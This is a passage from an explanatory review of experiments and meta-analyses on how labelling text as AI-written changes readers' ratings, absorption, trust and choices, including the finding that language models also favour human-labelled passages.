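The label made a bigger difference when readers chose between two texts. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) collected 16,200 judgements from paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each comparing a human text with an AI text on the same subject. The human texts were introductions to Wikipedia articles, summaries of news stories and paragraphs arguing for a position. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model wrote the AI versions. The workers chose the more readable introduction, the clearer and more relevant summary, or the paragraph that better supported its argument.

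One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels, with the AI text labeled as human.

| Task | No labels: chose the human text | Correct labels: chose the text labelled human | Swapped labels: chose the text labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |
| Summarising news | 45.0% | 60.8% | 76.5% |
| Arguing a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

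Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts. They could not tell which introductions or arguments were human, and were right about the summaries 57% of the time. With labels, most of them chose the text labeled human. A human label raised a text's share of the choices by 15 to 22 percentage points, whether or not the label was true. The abstract's figure of "over 30%" is a relative increase. The rise from 48.8% to 64.8%, for example, is 16 points, or about 33%.

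These judgements are harder to defend than a lower rating for an AI poem, because a paragraph is no less readable when a machine wrote it. Fear of invented facts is a weak justification too. Everyone who judged the summaries had the full article to compare them with, and Zhu and colleagues found no invented facts in the sample of outputs they checked.

Even so, the result probably overstates how much people dislike AI text. The two texts were often close in quality, and a forced choice can turn a slight preference into a clear majority. Showing "Human Generated" beside "AI Generated" also makes the study's purpose fairly obvious, and the label is the easiest difference to spot for a worker who wants to finish quickly. In the creative-writing experiments, each participant saw only one text and one label, so the 57% figure is probably a better guide to how readers react to a label on its own.

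### Absorption and counter-arguing

Readers could enjoy a story just as much and still rate it lower afterwards. Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, measured something closer to the experience of reading by asking participants how far the story had drawn them in (transportation) and how much they had argued with it in their heads (counter-arguing). Absorbed readers tend to argue less, which is one reason stories can be persuasive.

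Two researchers took human-written stories from earlier research and had GPT-4 write versions from the published descriptions. According to Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'*, one story was about 1,100 words long and the other two, on health, were about 480. Some participants saw the stories labeled with the correct author, and others saw them labeled with the wrong one.

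Across the three experiments, the AI label made readers less absorbed in the story, more inclined to argue with it, and less likely to end up with beliefs in line with it. The text itself had different effects. Readers argued less with the AI versions than with the human ones in two experiments and about as much in the third. They were less absorbed by the AI version in one experiment and about equally absorbed in the other two. That is a smaller advantage for human writers than the pair's article in Down To Earth suggests. In Discover Magazine's *Your next favorite story won't be written by AI*, they call the label effect their one clear finding.

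This means a health campaign could use AI to write a story that readers resist less, then lose that benefit by labelling it as AI-written. Chu and Liu's measures rely on what people report after reading, so a reader who disapproves of AI fiction might claim to have been less absorbed than they were. But the label also affected what readers believed about the subject of the story, which is harder to explain as a way of expressing disapproval of AI.

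In two experiments with 325 and 489 people, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction, although the effect depended on genre. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so the participants can't have been reacting to the chatbot prose that became common later.

### Limits of these experiments

Most of these participants read one short text, once. They had not chosen it, and they knew nothing about its author beyond the label. Over the length of a novel, readers might forget the label or mind it more, and results from 500-word stories can't show which. The usual human label was also only "a participant in a prior study", and a favourite novelist's name would probably widen the gap between ratings of human-labelled and AI-labelled texts.

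Raj and colleagues also had no group that was told nothing about the author. The readers they call "blind" saw a human label and believed that a person had written the piece. The 6.2% difference they found could therefore reflect a penalty for AI, favouritism towards humans, or both. The unlabelled group in the study by Zhu and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because choosing the human-labelled text meant rejecting the AI-labelled one.

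Most participants were paid volunteers from online platforms. Dolan notes that such platforms tend to attract somewhat tech-savvy people, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them more or less tolerant of AI. Participants were also paid to read to the end, so their ratings don't capture customers who would close the page because they dislike the label.

The creative-writing experiments ended in June 2024, when far fewer people used AI. The penalty lasted throughout the 15-month project, but it could continue, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

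The researchers made sure participants knew the supposed author before they rated the text. A small notice at the foot of an article might do much less, and many texts carry no notice at all. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes research in which people who received ordinary messages did not naturally suspect that AI had written them. Even those who read that AI might have been involved formed impressions much closer to those of people who believed a human wrote the message. Molnar, who worked on that research, thinks the penalty applies only when people know or strongly suspect that the sender used AI.

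## Why the label lowers ratings

Readers who learn that AI wrote a text may decide that nobody meant the words, that nobody worked hard on them, or that whoever signed them is pretending. Each of these conclusions could lower a rating, and researchers have some evidence for all three. Much of that evidence comes from mediation analysis, a statistical method that can't establish causes as firmly as the experiments it accompanies.

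### What mediation analysis can show

Mediation analysis splits the effect of a label into a part that works through some belief and a part that doesn't. Suppose the belief is perceived authenticity, meaning how far readers feel that a text is a genuine expression of its author. In an invented example, an AI label lowers ratings by 0.8 points on a 7-point scale and lowers authenticity scores by 1.2 points. Among readers who saw the same label, those who gave one more point for authenticity also gave the text 0.5 more points overall. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.5 gives the part of the drop that seems to work through authenticity:

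$$-0.8 = \underbrace{(-1.2 \times 0.5)}_{\text{through authenticity}} + \underbrace{(-0.2)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

A researcher would report that authenticity accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 points, or three quarters of the label effect.

The 1.2 is reliable because readers were randomly assigned a label. The 0.5 is much less reliable because readers weren't randomly assigned to find the text authentic. Some people give generous scores for everything, so they will score a text high on both authenticity and quality even if neither affects the other. Others may dislike the text first and then call it inauthentic to explain why. Either way the 0.5 is too large, and the true figure could be zero. Asking about authenticity before asking for the rating doesn't help much, since readers form an opinion while they read. *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs* describes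 the same problem in trials of psychedelics, where doctors can randomise the drug but usually not the change in personality that is supposed to explain its benefits.

In one of the creative-writing experiments by Raj and colleagues, perceived effort, authenticity, emotion, meaningfulness and humanness could each account for the whole penalty. They can't all be the whole cause, so the method can rule out little. A better test is to change the belief itself and see whether the penalty changes too, and a few researchers have done this.

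### Authenticity and moral disgust

*The AI-Authorship Effect* (Kirk and Givi, 2025) reports seven preregistered experiments on emotional marketing messages. Newswise's *Do Customers Perceive AI-Written Communications as Less Authentic* describes one scenario, in which participants imagined receiving a heartfelt note from a salesperson who had helped them buy a set of weights. The note said their purchase had inspired him. Some participants believed he had written it, and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI wrote it felt that the note violated their moral principles, a reaction Kirk and Givi call moral disgust. They were also less willing to recommend the shop, and many gave it a poor score on a simulated review site.

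Kirk and Givi propose that when customers believe AI wrote a message, it seems less authentic, which disgusts them and makes them less loyal. Their mediation statistics fit this account, but such statistics can't by themselves show that the disgust causes the loss of loyalty. The more convincing evidence is that the effect was smaller when the message was factual, when AI had only edited the text, and when a chatbot signed the message in its own name.

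Readers minded AI writing less when the chatbot signed its own name. A lack of feeling can't explain this, because a chatbot has no more feelings when it signs. The difference is that no person was claiming the words as their own. When participants believed that the sender had reused an existing message, the effect reversed, and a person who copied emotional words lost more authenticity than an AI that did so. These customers therefore seem to have objected mainly to a sender passing off borrowed feelings, whether by using AI or in some other way. The reaction resembles the loss of legitimacy that people suffer when they disclose their own use of AI.

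The effect also shrank when participants believed that AI writes most marketing. Newswise reports that these participants expressed disgust, so the gap between human and AI messages may have narrowed because they had come to distrust both.

Objections to pretence can't fully explain the label effect, though. In most of the creative-writing experiments, the label openly named an AI as the author, much as the chatbot signed its own message, and ratings still fell. Kirk and Givi also measured loyalty and word of mouth, which depend on what people think of a company, and a person can be disgusted with a shop but still think its note was well written.

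### Effort

In 2004, Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb in which people judge how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it. In their first experiment, participants read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In the second, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings they believed had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort as much as novices did. In the third, people judged medieval armour from photographs, and the number of hours the blacksmith had supposedly spent affected their judgments more when the photograph was blurry. This suggests that people rely on effort most when quality is hard to judge directly.

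Readers who assume that AI writes in seconds will infer from an AI label that the text took almost no work. This explanation is plausible, but the poem result is the least secure of the three. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, a page in an atlas of replications, the painting result held, but the poem result failed at the first attempt and had mixed results in a revised second attempt. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) also found that what people inferred from effort depended on whether they had in mind that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Readers who think good writing takes talent have less reason to rate a text lower because it was written quickly.

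*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (Rae, 2024) tested how labels affect ratings of human-written texts. Each of 1,641 participants saw three news articles, travel descriptions, health posts or jokes. One was labeled with a person's name, one with the name and "with AI assistance", and one as AI-generated. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Person | Person with AI assistance | AI-generated |
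|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| Creator's qualifications | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| Effort (jokes excluded) | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |

The gaps in Rae's study are tiny, around a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and the overall test for effort narrowly missed statistical significance. The labels had no detectable effect on how original, well presented or trustworthy people found the texts. When Rae asked participants why they had picked one text over the others, almost nobody mentioned the label. So the labels slightly lowered people's opinion of the creator but barely changed their opinion of the text. This is some evidence against the effort heuristic, which predicts that a text will seem worse if it seems to have taken less work. But perceived effort fell by only 0.12 points, so any resulting change in the other ratings would be very hard to detect.

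Two other pieces of evidence support effort as an explanation. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) combined data from TikTok with six experiments. According to Prolific's summary, people engaged less with posts that disclosed AI, mainly because they felt less connected to creators who seemed to be making less effort. Signalling more effort reduced the drop, which tests the explanation more directly than mediation statistics can. Readers also mention effort themselves. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Japanese participants explained why their opinion of a writer had changed, and 103 of their 929 comments were about laziness or a lack of personal input. In 77 of those, the participant had learned that AI wrote or edited at least half of the text.

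But perceived effort is only part of the explanation. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants who saw relatively more effort in the human replies chose them more often. Overall, though, participants thought the AI's replies took more effort, and they still preferred to get empathy from a person.

### Feelings and experience

One possible reason is that readers believe an AI has no experience behind its words, since it has never lost a friend or regretted anything. Readers seem to use what they know about an author to work out what a text means, and they did so well before chatbots. *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) describes a 1991 experiment in which people read metaphorical statements attributed to either a famous poet or a computer program. Although the words were identical, people understood the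 statements faster, found them more meaningful and interpreted them more richly when they were attributed to the poet. The poet's fame probably explains some of the difference, but people also look harder for meaning when they assume the writer intended it.

The Japanese readers' comments fit this account too. After learning that AI had contributed 30% of a piece of imaginative writing, one reader called it skilful but no longer heartfelt. Another questioned the sincerity of an apology letter to which AI had contributed only 10%, or about two sentences.

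Direct tests give less support to the idea that readers mark AI down because it can't feel. If that were the reason, the article on AI's emotional abilities that Raj and colleagues tried should have reduced the penalty, and the penalty should have been larger for first-person pieces. Neither happened reliably. These results don't rule the explanation out, because the article was about skill, and a reader can accept that a model writes convincingly about grief while still believing it has never grieved.

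Bellaiche and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, found that people liked a painting more when they saw a story in it, and that this link was stronger for paintings labeled as AI-made. Viewers who can imagine a story may miss the artist less, and the same might be true of readers. But the researchers did not assign the stories at random, so this is a correlation.

### Human labour in symbolic goods

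In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) argue that people want human labour most in goods that express who they are, because they want those goods to be unique and expect machines to make identical ones.

In Granulo and colleagues' first study, 144 students imagined visiting a tattoo studio or a clinic, where either a person or a supervised robot could do the job with identical results. On a scale from 1 (robot) to 6 (human), their average preference was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for having one removed. In another study, 201 people imagined buying glasses. They preferred human production for the frames (4.47) and were roughly indifferent for the lenses (3.69). A mediation analysis attributed the difference to the wish for something unique, with no significant role for love, quality or importance.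 The researchers concede that they didn't measure precision, which probably matters for lenses.

Their poster experiment is the closest to writing, because a machine printed every copy and only the designer differed. Participants imagined being a doctor and chose between two drawings of a skull, one labeled as designed by a human and the other by an algorithm. On a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral, the preference for the human's design was about 5.0 for a poster to decorate the office and 4.5 for one to teach patients, averaged across both ways of labeling the skulls.

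This suggests that readers should resist AI more in a poem they might frame than in a manual. However, the participants only imagined purchases, and the machines were mostly robots. When Raj and colleagues asked readers to judge a story's artistry, the penalty didn't increase.

### Penalty or human favouritism

All of these explanations assume that readers mark AI text down. Readers may instead mark text up when they believe a person wrote it, and Zhang and Gosline have reported evidence of this human favouritism for marketing text. Such a bonus would give publishers a reason to advertise their human writers, whereas a penalty for AI text would give them a reason to avoid AI labels.

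Granulo and colleagues' poster results can't separate a dislike of machine design from a preference for human design, though the researchers thought they pointed to dislike. Every participant compared a human's poster with an algorithm's, so any shift away from one was a shift towards the other. Interest in the right-hand skull hardly depended on the poster's purpose when a human had designed it (4.39 for decoration, 4.30 for teaching), but it did when an algorithm had (2.31 and 3.25). Purpose could have mattered more in the second case simply because people thought the left-hand skull looked better on a wall.

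Some of the Japanese readers clearly gave a bonus to writing they believed was human. When told that a text contained no AI, many praised the writer's skill and sincerity more than before, which the researchers compare to the premium for handmade goods. GPT-4o wrote all of those texts, so the added praise was a response to the label. Readers can both reward human writing and penalize AI writing, and the relative size of the two effects probably depends on what readers assume about unlabeled text.

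### Language models prefer the human label too

Haverals and Martin asked 556 people and 13 AI models to choose which of two passages better matched a style, such as science fiction or Cockney. The researchers took 30 retellings, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They then had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plain opening version in each of the 30 styles. The table shows how often the judges chose GPT-4's passage.

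| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Every model was more sensitive to the label than the average person. In a second study, with passages by 14 models, the gap was 25.8 points, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4's prose.

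The human label named Queneau and his translator, which may have added literary prestige. The models behaved much the same with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the label credited "an award-winning AI". Haverals and Martin didn't repeat these checks with people, so Queneau's name could account for some of the 13.7 points.

The models also explained their choices, and their reasons changed with the labels. One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. With correct labels, the models chose that version in 11 of 38 runs. With swapped labels, they chose it in 23 of 36, and one praised it for leaving out the "e". People chose it less often when they thought a human wrote it (6 of 33) than when the labels were correct (12 of 31). Those groups are small, but they suggest that people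 stick to a clear rule they can check.

Haverals and Martin suspect that the models learned the bias. Their training text may often pair the word "AI" with criticism, and later training on human feedback rewards them for deferring to people. The experiment didn't test either idea, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice. Still, a model presumably isn't hoping to connect with an author or worrying that a salesperson has deceived it, so a preference for human labels can exist without any of the reasons that might justify it. Some human readers, though not necessarily all, may be repeating a common opinion in the same way.

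### Bias or reasonable preference

Labels changed people's answers even to questions about the words, such as whether a passage sounds Cockney, where the case for calling the effect a bias is clearest. Labels may also encourage people to think less. The Queneau readers took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 with them. In 132 comments, the Japanese readers explained their lower opinion of a writer by calling the text mechanical or unnatural, although they had read and rated it before they learned about the AI. The sentences they believed were human came from the same model.

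The comparison with forgery supports the other side. A collector who finds that her Vermeer is a modern copy will want her money back, even if no eye could tell the two apart, because she wanted a painting that Vermeer made. People who pay extra for a handmade bowl have a similar reason, and *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research, reports that people value an artwork more the longer the artist spent in direct contact with it. The argument is even stronger for personal messages, such as apologies and letters of condolence.

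The empathy experiment is the best evidence that readers can hold such a preference without misjudging the text. Its participants rated the AI's replies higher but still chose the human. If the source had simply distorted their view of quality, they should have rated the human replies higher too. Rae similarly found that readers thought less of the creator, with no detectable change in their opinion of the text.

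The comparison with forgery has limits, because an honest AI label doesn't deceive readers the way a forger deceives a buyer. A Vermeer is also scarce and can be resold, unlike a story on a website. The comparison also doesn't cover the most common complaint among the Japanese readers, which was that AI use made the writer less credible or expert (144 comments, about half of them on descriptive or analytical texts). That complaint is a prediction about whether the text is accurate and whether anyone checked it, so unlike a taste, it can be right or wrong.

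Most label experiments ask only for ratings, so the average penalty combines mistaken assumptions that AI text is bad with a preference for human authors, in proportions that nobody has measured. Those proportions affect how long the penalty is likely to last, because reading good AI text should gradually correct the assumptions, but better models won't change the preference. Puntoni, in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace*, expects the preference for human labour in symbolic goods to persist, and thinks it may even grow as machines do more.

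## Which contexts and audiences resist most

If readers penalize AI writing partly because they prefer human authors, the penalty should be large where the author matters to them and small where they only want information. Research on AI in general partly supports this, but the results vary so much that the average is a poor predictor of how readers will respond to any particular kind of writing.

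### How widely the results vary

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 comparisons between AI and humans from 172 studies with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI than to humans (Cohen's d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14).

The prediction interval is more useful to anyone wondering about a particular case. It is the range that should contain the true effect in about 95% of new, comparable situations, and here it runs from −1.20 to 0.78:

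$$-0.21 \pm 1.97 \times \sqrt{0.25 + 0.04^2} \approx -1.20 \text{ to } 0.78$$

The 0.25 is the estimated variance of the true effect across situations, and the 0.04 is the uncertainty about the average. More studies would shrink the 0.04 but not the 0.25, so the interval would stay wide. At its lower end, −1.20, only about 12% of people who got the AI would rate it above the average rating for the human. At its upper end, 0.78, about 78% would. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly a third of them favour AI.

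Some of this variation follows the use of the AI. *Descriptive Statistics*, the results page that accompanies the paper, gives these averages:

| Use of AI | Average d | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | −0.80 | 7 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
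| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |

People seem to resist most where a mistake could injure them or take away their freedom, though the transport figure is based on only seven comparisons. None of the categories is specific to writing. The closest is probably entertainment and lifestyle, whose figure of −0.18 is not far from the 0.24 penalty in the creative-writing experiments.

Aversion also varied with the type of AI. It was strongest for robots (−0.83, from 13 comparisons), while algorithms, assistants and general "AI systems" all fell between −0.17 and −0.24. Aversion was −0.28 when the AI worked mostly on its own and −0.05 when it had limited autonomy. It was −0.27 when the human alternative was an expert and about zero when the human was not. The expert result is another reason to think that a favourite novelist's name would widen the gap between human and AI labels.

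Aversion was similar for objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26), and chance could easily explain the gap. By contrast, the distinction made a large difference to clicks on ads for dating and financial advice.

Study design also affected the results. Aversion was −0.38 when the same people judged both the AI and the human, and −0.19 when each person saw only one. Readers choosing between two labelled texts showed a similar pattern. *Not all AI is created equal* also concludes in its abstract that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in its results only weakly support this. Aversion was a little smaller when people had money at stake or had to act on their preference, but neither difference was statistically reliable. It was no smaller in field settings, which supplied only 21 of the 440 comparisons.

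Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from 136 studies and got a similar average, −0.15. After adjusting for other study features, they found almost the reverse for behaviour, with people accepting AI less when researchers measured what they did instead of what they thought.

### Capability and personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) proposes a Capability–Personalization Framework, in which people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and they don't think the task needs personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer the human. Across 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans when either failed (d = −0.50).

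The online supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results into four groups. These are the averages after the researchers removed eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Resistance is no stronger when both conditions fail than when only one does. In the supplement, the researchers also replaced personal treatment with how emotional the task was. Where AI seemed more capable, people did not turn against it for emotional tasks (0.18, compared with 0.07 for unemotional ones), so emotion alone doesn't seem to put people off.

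The evidence calls for caution, partly because coders rather than the participants judged how capable AI seemed in each situation. If the coders shared the participants' opinions, the capability half of the theory comes close to the truism that people prefer whoever they think is better. The personal-treatment half is more informative. The evidence is also dated, since the newest article in the analysis is from 2022, and only a handful of the articles concern writing, mainly automated news.

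Even so, the framework is a handy way to sort kinds of writing. **The table below is an illustration, and its answers are guesses about what most readers believe.**

| Text | Does AI seem more capable? | Does it seem to need personal treatment? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather report | Yes | No | Appreciation |
| Product description | Depends on the reader | No | Either |
| Condolence note | Depends on the reader | Yes | Aversion |
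| Novel | No | Debatable | Aversion |

A weather report is calculated from measurements, which most people probably trust a machine to do, and everyone in town gets the same report. So readers should be happy with an AI label, or even prefer it.

Every shopper sees the same product description, so the predicted reaction to an AI label depends on how capable shoppers think the software is. They should welcome the label if they think software lists a coat's materials more accurately than a copywriter, but not if they expect it to invent a waterproof lining.

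A condolence note is for one person about one death. Even someone convinced that AI writes more graceful notes should prefer a friend's.

Novels are a hard case for the framework. Lu, one of the researchers, describes the need for personal treatment in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) as a wish to be recognised as a unique individual. Novels don't do that for their readers, since every buyer gets the same words. On this reading, the only obstacle to AI novels is that people think humans write better ones, and a run of excellent AI novels could remove it. But MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* defines the same condition as a need for human sensitivity or a personalised approach. On that definition, readers would probably resist AI novels however good they were. The framework doesn't settle the question, because many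 fiction readers want the *author* to be an individual, which is different from wanting to be treated as one themselves.

The writer and the reader may also disagree about how personal a text is. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter sees CV screening as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal. A company could easily make the same mistake with a letter about a late refund.

### Practical and pleasurable goods

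Resistance to AI-written product descriptions might also depend on what the product is for. Longoni and Cian (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, studied recommendations and found that people trust AI more for practical qualities and humans more for pleasurable ones. In one experiment, described by Cian's business school, Darden, people chose between a property picked by an estate agent and one picked by an algorithm. When they thought about practical value, 60% took the algorithm's choice, but when they thought about how much fun it would be to live there, 76% took the agent's.

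Their cake experiment is closer to a label experiment on text. *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (2020) reports that participants ate identical chocolate cake after being told that either an AI or a human chocolatier had selected the ingredients. Those who had the "AI" cake found it less tasty but healthier, a difference that a single quality score would have hidden.

The preference for AI on practical matters reversed when people wanted a recommendation matched to their own tastes, which fits Qin and colleagues' framework. When an AI narrowed down the options and a human made the final choice, the combination did as well as a human alone, even for chocolate. If the same holds for writing, a shop should lose little by crediting a snow shovel's specifications to AI, and more by crediting a perfume's description to AI, unless a person visibly made the final choices. But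 Longoni and Cian tested advice about products, not product descriptions, and in the creative-writing experiments, crediting a person who used AI didn't help.

### Messages of comfort

Personal treatment matters most in messages of support. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complicated personal situation, then gave each person a reply from a human or an AI, labeled truthfully or falsely as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that when the labels in that experiment were truthful, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

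Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that outsiders judged AI replies to people with personal problems more compassionate than replies from trained crisis responders, even when the replies were correctly labeled as AI or human. Outsiders may be judging how kind the words are, while the person with the problem also wants somebody to care.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who found identical AI-written messages more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human's reply when a chatbot's was available at once. Participants' good feelings also faded if they suspected that the human had used AI to write or edit the message.

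When people could choose, the preference for humans was consistent but mild. In the four studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants chose a human reply 57–62% of the time. The fourth study used situations from participants' own lives, and they knew they would receive the replies they chose. About 48% chose the human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time, and the rest split evenly. So even when people prefer human replies on average, a substantial minority may prefer AI.

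Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, suggest a reason for that minority. In six studies with 3,341 employed Americans, people who had suffered a minor slight, such as a rude remark, received support from an AI or a human. They worried less about being judged when they believed the support came from an AI, and they felt better afterwards. They also expected little empathy from AI, so its support was more likely to exceed their expectations.

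This finding counts against the idea that people always want a human for personal matters. The belief that nobody is behind the words makes an AI's sympathy seem hollow, but it also means that nobody is there to think less of you. The researchers studied only small slights and measured feelings straight afterwards, so the result may not extend to bereavement. They also warn that low expectations of AI may change as people use it more.

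These experiments don't show how people react when a friend sends an AI-written condolence note. The humans in them were mostly strangers, and some people value a stranger's sympathy little more than a machine's. People have reason to expect a friend's own words, which an AI-written note doesn't give them.

### Workplace email and social media posts

The setting of a message can matter even when its point stays the same. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT supported remote work. After reading it, participants learned either that JT had written it alone, that JT had refined it with an AI tool, or that AI had written it without JT's input. They then rated how trustworthy JT seemed, from 1 to 7.

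| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI help lowered JT's score by about 0.8 points in the social media post but had no detectable effect in the email. One participant wrote that social media posts should be "authentic and from the heart", and people may expect colleagues to use tools at work. The difference between the email and the post is statistically reliable but small, and some of it could be due to their wording, which was adapted to each medium.

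JT's ratings were about 1.4 points lower in both settings when AI wrote the whole text, a Cohen's d of around 1.1. That is more than four times the average penalty in the creative-writing experiments, but the studies measured different things. Raj and colleagues asked readers how good a story was, while Sahebi and colleagues asked whether JT was honest and sincere after telling some participants that JT had sent out opinions a machine wrote without oversight. That information would be expected to lower JT's ratings, so the result is better evidence about a person's reputation than about how readers judge prose.

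More people misremembered the author when AI was involved (18% with AI help and 22% with AI alone, compared with 4% for JT alone). The main analysis excluded everyone who misremembered, but including them gave the same results.

### Age, experience and attitude

The pooled studies don't show that young people mind AI less. Zehnle and colleagues found no relationship between aversion and participants' average age or the share of women. Li and colleagues also found none, and no difference between students and other people.

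Both analyses are weak evidence about age because they compared studies by their participants' average age. Most experiments recruit a mixture of ages, so the averages don't differ much, and a real gap between 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds could go unnoticed. Li and colleagues estimated that acceptance falls by 0.007 for each extra year of age. Over 50 years that would add up to 0.35, more than the average aversion, although the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

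The empathy studies allow a rough comparison with less of this problem. Two of them used nearly the same procedure, one with online participants averaging 37 years old and the other with students averaging 19. The older group chose the human reply 57.1% of the time and the students 57.8%. If anything, the students favored AI less, since 16% chose its replies most of the time, compared with 25% of the older group. But the students were mostly women at one American university, so they don't represent young people in general.

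Differences between countries are just as unclear. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, but Li and colleagues found slightly higher acceptance in English-speaking countries, where both are high. Zehnle and colleagues found no reliable difference between America, Europe and Asia.

Experience with AI should matter too, but the evidence is thin. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how much they had used AI, and adjusting for their answers didn't change the penalty. Random assignment had already spread experienced users about evenly across the groups, so the adjustment was unlikely to change the average penalty even if those users were less harsh. Testing whether experience reduces the penalty would require comparing heavy users with everyone else.

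The clearest hints about who resists most come from work these researchers cite. Böhm and colleagues found some evidence in 2023 that good past experiences with AI reduce aversion to its advice. Another group found that university students who trust generative AI more are less resistant to using it. Both results are about using AI, and someone who happily uses it to write emails may still resent receiving an AI-written one.

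### Whether resistance is fading

Zehnle and colleagues also sorted their comparisons by date and by the kind of response researchers measured. One kind was judgements, which are opinions about things like competence or performance.

| Studies published | All responses | Judgements | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
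| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Aversion fell sharply in the most recent period and disappeared for judgements of competence, but people still liked AI less and chose it less often. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance rose by about 0.02 a year. At that rate, the average aversion they measured, 0.15, would reach zero in seven or eight years.

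Applying this trend directly to AI writing would be a mistake. The newest studies in the table date from 2023, so few of them can have involved ChatGPT or similar tools. Researchers also tested different products in 2022 than in 2012, and some of the decline may reflect that difference instead of a change in attitudes. In the creative-writing experiments, which kept the task much more consistent, the penalty did not fade between March 2023 and June 2024. The large loss of trust that Sahebi and colleagues found is even more recent.

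Public opinion of AI also hasn't improved in the way the table might suggest. In 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. In an AP-NORC poll that October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

These surveys are compatible with the experiments, because someone can worry about jobs or human survival and still accept that an AI summarises a report well. This fits the finding that the gap in judgements of competence has vanished while the gap in feelings remains. But if dislike of AI affects how people react to an AI label, the penalty could grow even as the writing improves. Testing this would require showing the same texts and labels to comparable readers several years apart, which none of these studies did.

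## Whether lower ratings change what people read, pay for and believe

Most of the experiments described so far asked readers for an opinion. Far fewer have tested whether an AI label also makes people read less, pay less or believe less. Most of these find that the label affects behaviour and beliefs less than it affects ratings. This difference is hard to establish, though, because a small drop in ratings should cause only a small drop in anything else, and experiments can easily miss small drops.

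### Paying to finish a story

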